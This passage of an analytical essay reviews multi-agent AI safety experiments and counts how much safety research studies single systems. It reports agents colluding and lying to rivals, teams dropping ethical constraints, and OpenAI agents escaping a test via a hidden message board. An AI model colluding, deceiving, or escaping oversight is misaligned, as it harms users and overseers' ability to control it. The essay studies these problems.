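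In groups of four, users ended up with 57–91% of the possible gains, depending on the game. In groups of 64, they got 4–23%, and most had switched to selfish strategies.

The arithmetic of the first game shows why size matters. Each agent has one unit to keep or contribute, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. In a group of *n*, an agent that contributes gets back

2/*n*

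from its own contribution. That is 0.5 in a group of four, so contributing costs it half a unit, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, where it loses nearly everything it puts in. Small groups also have a better chance of consisting entirely of cooperators, who then do very well and attract imitators. The agents couldn't talk, build reputations or punish anyone, so the experiment shows what happens without institutions and doesn't test whether they would help.

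In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, 2026), six agents contributed to a fund over ten rounds, and a catastrophe could destroy their remaining money if the fund missed its target. Several of the five models tested could identify which action paid better at each level of risk, but their contributions changed little when the risk changed. In groups that mixed different models, one agent that gave too little in the last round could make an otherwise successful group fail. A developer who only asked each model which move was right would miss this behavior.

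### Ethics in an organisation

An agent may also drop an ethical constraint because it thinks another agent is handling it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs inspired by real American enforcement cases. In one, the agents had to make a regional bank more profitable and weren't told that a real bank had done so through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved software for recommending news and for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

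Teams of agents running Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap that an AI grader found. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents objected, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them.

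With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both recommended less misinformation than before, but the gap was just as large. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because one of them scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone. So a team of well-behaved agents can behave worse than a single agent, but this depends on the model and the task.

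### Which failures better models may fix

Abandoned code, unread messages and gullibility look like plain incompetence. Newer Claude models are better at getting code accepted and at spotting liars, and a simple check fixed many of the failures caused by unread messages. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents directly for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts. If they do, today's results are probably a poor guide to how well teams of agents will write software in two years.

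The results on pooling information are harder to interpret. The jump to 85% with Mythos 5 suggests that better models will learn to do it, but the group still does much worse than one agent with all the facts.

Failures that come from the agents' incentives should last longer. If higher prices earn a seller more money, a better profit-maximiser has at least as much reason to keep them high. Better agents likewise have at least as much reason to withhold contributions in a group of 64 where each gets back 3% of what it contributes, or to cut safety testing as the two companies' AIs did. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation. Better agents could negotiate better agreements, as Christiano and Shulman expected, but only if they can enforce them.

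Agents should also remain similar as long as millions of people use copies of a few models. Making the models more capable won't stop the copies from all choosing the same clever plan at the same time.

Other failures depend on what developers reward. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied to rivals and formed cartels. Anthropic traced this to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. But agents that deal with strangers need some ability to resist hostile agents, so developers can't always leave such training out.

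Externally enforced rules may reduce collusion among AI agents more dependably than instructions do. Keppo and colleagues found that telling agents to avoid collusion changed their behaviour. But Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which such instructions failed when collusion was profitable, while externally enforced rules reduced it.

### From simulations to real use

Most of these experiments used copies of one model with similar instructions, which probably exaggerates how alike agents would be in real use. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different companies. The pricing results suggest such differences could matter a lot. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a simpler learning program, the price was only 2–8% above the competitive level.

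Simulations can also understate the problems agents would face in real use. Most of these agents worked for a few hours in a closed environment, with no criminals trying to exploit them. The evidence is much better for Claude than for other models, since Anthropic's staff or fellows did much of the work.

Some of the measurements in *Worse Together* also need checking. An AI judge decided whether agents had consented to losing their queued jobs and whether agents had made things up about people, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. The main scores came directly from the records of each run. Repeating the work is expensive, since running every scenario in MAMUBench once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario.

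Situations like those in the experiments are becoming common. Paliskara and colleagues note that several people's agents can already add food to one DoorDash order. Real programs have also overused a shared resource, much as the simulated agents did. According to Willis and colleagues, programs gathering training data for language models sent so many requests to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down.

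The most dramatic real case is the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in the summer of 2026. Some of them justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for that test and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. Anderson adds that an agent probably wouldn't have found the group's hidden message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group clearly made its members more capable, because they used methods that others had posted. Measuring how much worse the group made their behaviour would require running the same agents on the same test without the message board.

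## How much safety research is about a single system, and why?

According to Hammond and colleagues, most safety work concerns the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. Tomašev and colleagues agree, and add that this work has rested on the assumption that AGI will be monolithic. Safety researchers have long tested individual AI systems, but nearly all the experiments with groups of agents date from 2024 or later. Counting papers and people can show how much research is about one system, but it is harder to show that a belief about AGI was the cause, because other explanations predict similar counts.

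### Cleaning robots and video clips

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes five problems using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it is rewarded only for removing dirt, or cover a mess to stop itself from seeing it. Its owners won't have time to check everything it does. It needs to learn that putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is dangerous, preferably without trying it, and habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

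All five problems can arise with a single robot, even one that couldn't take over the world. A company that sold cleaning robots would want to solve them regardless of its views on superintelligence.

Reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out as a research agenda in 2018, deals with the difficulty of writing down what a user wants. In a version that Christiano and colleagues had tested the year before, a person compares pairs of short video clips of an AI's behaviour, and a separate model learns to score the clips. If clips A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the model's prediction of how likely the person is to prefer A is

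1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If one clip scores 2 points higher than another, the person is expected to choose it about 88% of the time. Developers adjust the scores to fit the person's choices, then train the AI to behave in ways that score highly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of a person who consistently marks down clips in which the AI falls off a cliff. The AI learns to avoid cliffs without anyone programming a rule about them.

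This method became reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use to train chatbots. It can involve thousands of raters, but it usually combines their choices into one set of scores, which treats people who disagree as if they were one principal. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score ends up about 0.4 higher, and an AI trained purely to maximise its score will give answer A every time.

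Everitt and colleagues also compared the research agendas that various organisations published by 2018 and found seven groups of problems that came up repeatedly. Six were about building an AI system that has the right goals, keeps them, accepts correction, resists attackers, learns safely and makes decisions people can understand. The seventh was AI's effect on society, which only one agenda was broad enough to cover.

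Multi-agent systems appear in a further list of less obvious problems that had received less attention, but the entry is about copying one AI and letting the copies act in parallel. Another item is an AI that creates helpers, which may keep running after somebody shuts down the original. This 2018 overview of the field therefore hardly covered AIs with different owners.

### Debate and amplification

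Two well-known proposals from the same period do use several AIs. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two instances of an AI argue about a question and criticise each other's reasoning, and a person decides who won. A flaw is usually easier to recognise than to find. An engineer might miss a weak joint on page 612 of a bridge design, but could confirm the problem once a debater pointed it out.

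Iterated amplification starts from the idea that a person with many copies of a trusted AI can usually do better work than a person alone. Developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, give the person copies of the new AI, and repeat. If the person consults ten copies each time, the third new AI imitates a process that would have needed 1,000 copies of the original.

In both proposals, one developer controls all the copies and decides what to reward them for. The aim is a single trained system that serves its principal well. There are no rival companies or strangers' agents to bargain with.

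The copies could still collude. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that collusion would undermine any safety plan that sets AI models against each other. If two debaters both kept quiet about the weak point in an argument, for example, their debate would be worthless. Hammond and colleagues say that a growing number of safety proposals are implicitly multi-agent. How much research is about a single system therefore depends partly on whether debate is counted as single-system or multi-agent work.

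### Counting papers and people

Delaney and colleagues collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and put each into one category, and none of the 80 was about multi-agent safety. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback (a category that includes debate and amplification), 19 about understanding what happens inside models, 10 about robustness and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities. The other 11 covered five smaller topics, such as honesty and power-seeking.

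The count of zero is too low, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. Their search missed Melting Pot, a set of DeepMind tests for tendencies such as cooperation, partly because its title lacked the search keywords. DeepMind also had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, which didn't describe its work as safety research. But if the search missed ten multi-agent safety papers and no others, that category would still have made up only 11% of the total.

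Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) allows a wider and more recent count, covering academics and nonprofits as well as companies. It lists the year's work under dozens of research agendas, and "Multi-agent first" is one of its main headings. The totals below leave out its separate lists for each company and count a paper twice if it appears under two agendas.

| Group of agendas | Outputs listed | Share |
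|---|---|---|
| Training and controlling models' behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Understanding models from the inside | 202 | 26% |
| Testing models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent first | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems that are safe by construction | 13 | 2% |

The 8% figure overstates the share of research about multiple AI systems, because some of the agendas under the multi-agent heading are about multiple people. One is about whose values an AI should follow, for example, which is a problem even if there is only one AI. Only two of the six agendas are specifically about aligning several AIs, and they account for 24 outputs, or 3%. A broader definition that included debate, AIs that supervise other AIs, and "control" (ways of using an AI safely even if it is working against its developers) would bring the share to about 13%. On any of these definitions,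 the great majority of the research is about one system at a time.

The staff estimates are even more lopsided. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people, "in some sense", adjust models' behaviour through training. Its estimates for the six multi-agent agendas total 40 to 65 people, probably with some counted more than once, since the same names appear under several agendas.

These figures are rough. The compilers say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* pointed out that all three outputs listed for one agenda had made-up titles but correct links. A few mistakes like that would hardly change the percentages.

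How the compilers searched matters more. According to the review's *Methodology*, they looked for papers that mentioned AI safety, AI alignment or "steerability", and for everything by about 120 safety researchers. They also read the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. They could easily have missed an economist who studied bargaining between software agents and never used the word "safety". The review also leaves out policy and technical standards, which would include many proposals for governing a market of agents.

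The multi-agent heading was new in 2025, which suggests that the subject was growing, but the whole review also grew that year, from about 300 links to about 800. *Methodology* attributes this to both a growing field and a more thorough search. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) was based on only about an hour of work per entry.

### What experts would pay for

Experts seem keener on multi-agent research than these totals suggest. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked researchers to rate each from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant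 progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7th |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8th |
| Safety and new abilities in groups of agents | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 11th |

Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30. But only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part, and each rated just a few areas, so each average in the table comes from six or seven people. If one person had rated the importance of testing groups 3 instead of 5, that area would have fallen from 7th to 14th.

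O'Brien and colleagues also asked people to rate only the subjects they knew well. The people who rated multi-agent research had probably chosen to work on it, and may have thought it important for that reason. The same is true of every other subject, so the ranking still has some value, but it shows only that the few people who know the area well think money would help, not that the field as a whole wants to change direction.

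### Testing one model at a time

Most testing also involves one model at a time. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though they will soon interact. Anthropic has since tested groups of its own agents, but most group experiments still use copies of a single model.

There are practical reasons to study one system at a time. A company can decide whether to release its model, but not which other agents it will interact with. Ten leading models can form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four, before anyone varies their instructions or tools. Testing a model with a competitor's unreleased one would also require the competitor's help. Delaney and colleagues mention that companies might be reluctant to discuss trade secrets and that such cooperation could raise antitrust concerns.

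Public benchmarks also focus on individual models, as Singer and Garzino Demo point out in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). One benchmark they cite tests models on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A model's score is the same whether a company runs one copy or 10,000, so we can learn little from it about what a team of agents could achieve with good tools and organisation.

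Official guidance has started to cover groups of agents. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, and a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of the companion report's ten principles is "Multi-Agent Stability". Most of the others, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and being able to interrupt it, are principles developers can apply to one agent at a time.

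### Why one system?

Tomašev and colleagues are clearly right that most safety research is about single systems. Their suggestion that this focus rests on a belief in a monolithic AGI is much more doubtful. If that belief were the main cause, we would expect researchers who didn't hold it to have studied something else, but many of them studied single systems too.

Some safety research on single systems doesn't depend on imagining one AI in charge of the world. In one of the agendas that Everitt and colleagues compared, by Ion Stoica and colleagues at Berkeley, the connection to AGI "has all but vanished". Yet the problems it shared with the other agendas included defending a system against manipulated inputs, explaining its decisions and letting it keep learning safely. Robustness research also owes a lot to the discovery that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier badly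 mislabel it, which is alarming even in a system that only classifies images. Delaney and colleagues explain that unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a model, first became popular because of privacy rules such as the European right to erasure.

Christiano pictured a world of many AIs, but he thought the alignment problem would be much the same there, so he still helped develop learning from human feedback, debate and amplification.

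The singleton picture also doesn't explain well which single-system problems became popular. The research most characteristic of the unified optimiser, on how an agent can trust its successors and reason about itself, is now about as rare as multi-agent research. It should be common if the field had inherited its priorities from the singleton picture. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 772 outputs, of which 14 are about agent foundations or tiling agents and 24 are about aligning several AIs. In the older count of company papers, the category that combined agent foundations with two other approaches had only two papers.

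A defender of the inheritance explanation could plausibly reply that an assumption can influence people who have never thought about it. For example, a researcher who writes "the agent" and "the environment" in every paper already treats all other agents as part of the environment. But this habit didn't come from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Everitt and colleagues describe the rational agent framework, in which one clearly separate entity observes the world and acts on it, as pervasive in the study of AI generally, so safety researchers could have picked it up from an introductory course.

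Hammond and colleagues accept simplicity as one reason for the neglect of multi-agent risks, and it explains these cases better. Predicting what ten agents will do together requires knowing a fair amount about what each will do. That is a reason to start with one agent whatever you believe about the future, so it applies to both Christiano and the Berkeley researchers.

However, the simplicity of the single-agent case doesn't explain when people start on the multi-agent one. Nobody had solved the single-agent case by 2026, but funders still put millions into multi-agent research. Some multi-agent problems are also fairly simple. The apple-gathering agents DeepMind studied in 2017 were much easier to study than a large language model. The specialists who answered the survey also thought $10 million would lead to real progress on testing groups of agents.

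Companies' products are a better guide to the timing. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diverse teams of AIs would be better at making discoveries than any single model, and complain that the industry thinks almost entirely about single models. Companies announce models one by one, and topping a leaderboard attracts customers, investors and staff. Companies can also reliably improve a single model by giving it more parameters, data and computing power.

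Singer and Garzino Demo treat all this as part of one individualistic way of thinking, along with companies' plans for AGI and researchers' focus on aligning one superintelligence. But the commercial part doesn't depend on the rest, since a company whose staff all expected a society of agents would still want to top the leaderboard.

The distribution of company papers across topics also fits commercial incentives fairly well. Human feedback was the most popular subject, and it makes chatbots more useful as well as safer. Companies had weaker incentives to study multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues point out that when one system fails, it is clear which company made it, but when several interact badly, it may be unclear whom to blame. That makes multi-agent safety less urgent for a company's reputation and harder to regulate. They expected it to become more relevant as companies built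 AI that acts on its own, but they didn't expect companies' incentives to shift strongly towards it.

This explanation is also incomplete. Early work at MIRI had no product behind it, and 24% of the company papers were about understanding models from the inside, which is less obviously useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that such work suits academics because it can lead to publications and doesn't need the largest models. Researchers at companies also like to publish, so they may choose it for a similar reason.

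Like multi-agent safety, control had no company papers by July 2024, but Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control for the following year's review. Control mostly concerns AI that a single developer is using, so a count of zero needn't mean that researchers had the wrong picture of AGI. Control was new, and it grew quickly once one paper had shown how to do the experiments. Newness doesn't fully explain the lack of company papers on multi-agent safety, since Dafoe and colleagues had published their agenda for cooperative AI in 2020.

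Shared funders and forums may explain some of that delay. If safety researchers mostly read each other and apply to the same few donors, they can easily overlook similar work elsewhere, such as that of DeepMind's game theory team. The counts would miss that work too, because the people compiling reviews look in the same places. The survey has the same problem, since O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they already knew.

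But some donors now fund research based on both pictures. Arb Research lists the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving as a backer of both unlearning and tools for aligning multiple AIs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports theoretical work on both single and multiple agents, and DeepMind helps to fund four of the six multi-agent agendas. There is less evidence about the earlier period, when a few donors with strong views could have had much more influence.

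Simplicity and commerce seem to explain most of the single-system research since about 2016, and the singleton picture rather little of it. The next few years should test this better. If simplicity matters most, multi-agent research will stay small until researchers make much more progress on single agents. If commerce matters most, companies will study teams of their own agents, because they sell those teams and will get the blame when one fails. They will do much less work on encounters between different companies' agents unless outside funders pay for it or governments require it.
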